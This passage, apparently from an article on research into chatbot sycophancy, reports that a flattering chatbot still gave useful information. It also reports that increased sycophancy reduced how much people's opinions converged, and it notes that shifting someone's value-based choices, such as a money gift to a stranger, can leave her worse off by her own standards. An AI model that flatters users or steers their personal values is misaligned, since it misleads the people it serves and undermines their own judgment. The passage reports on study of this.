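The chatbot seems to have given people useful information as well as flattery, because they also did slightly better on tasks with a correct answer. Opinions converged less when the researchers made it more sycophantic, so the flattery did some harm. But in tasks that depend on a person's own values, moving closer to others is not necessarily an improvement. Someone who wanted to give a stranger half the money, and gave less after talking to the chatbot, may have made a worse decision by her own standards.
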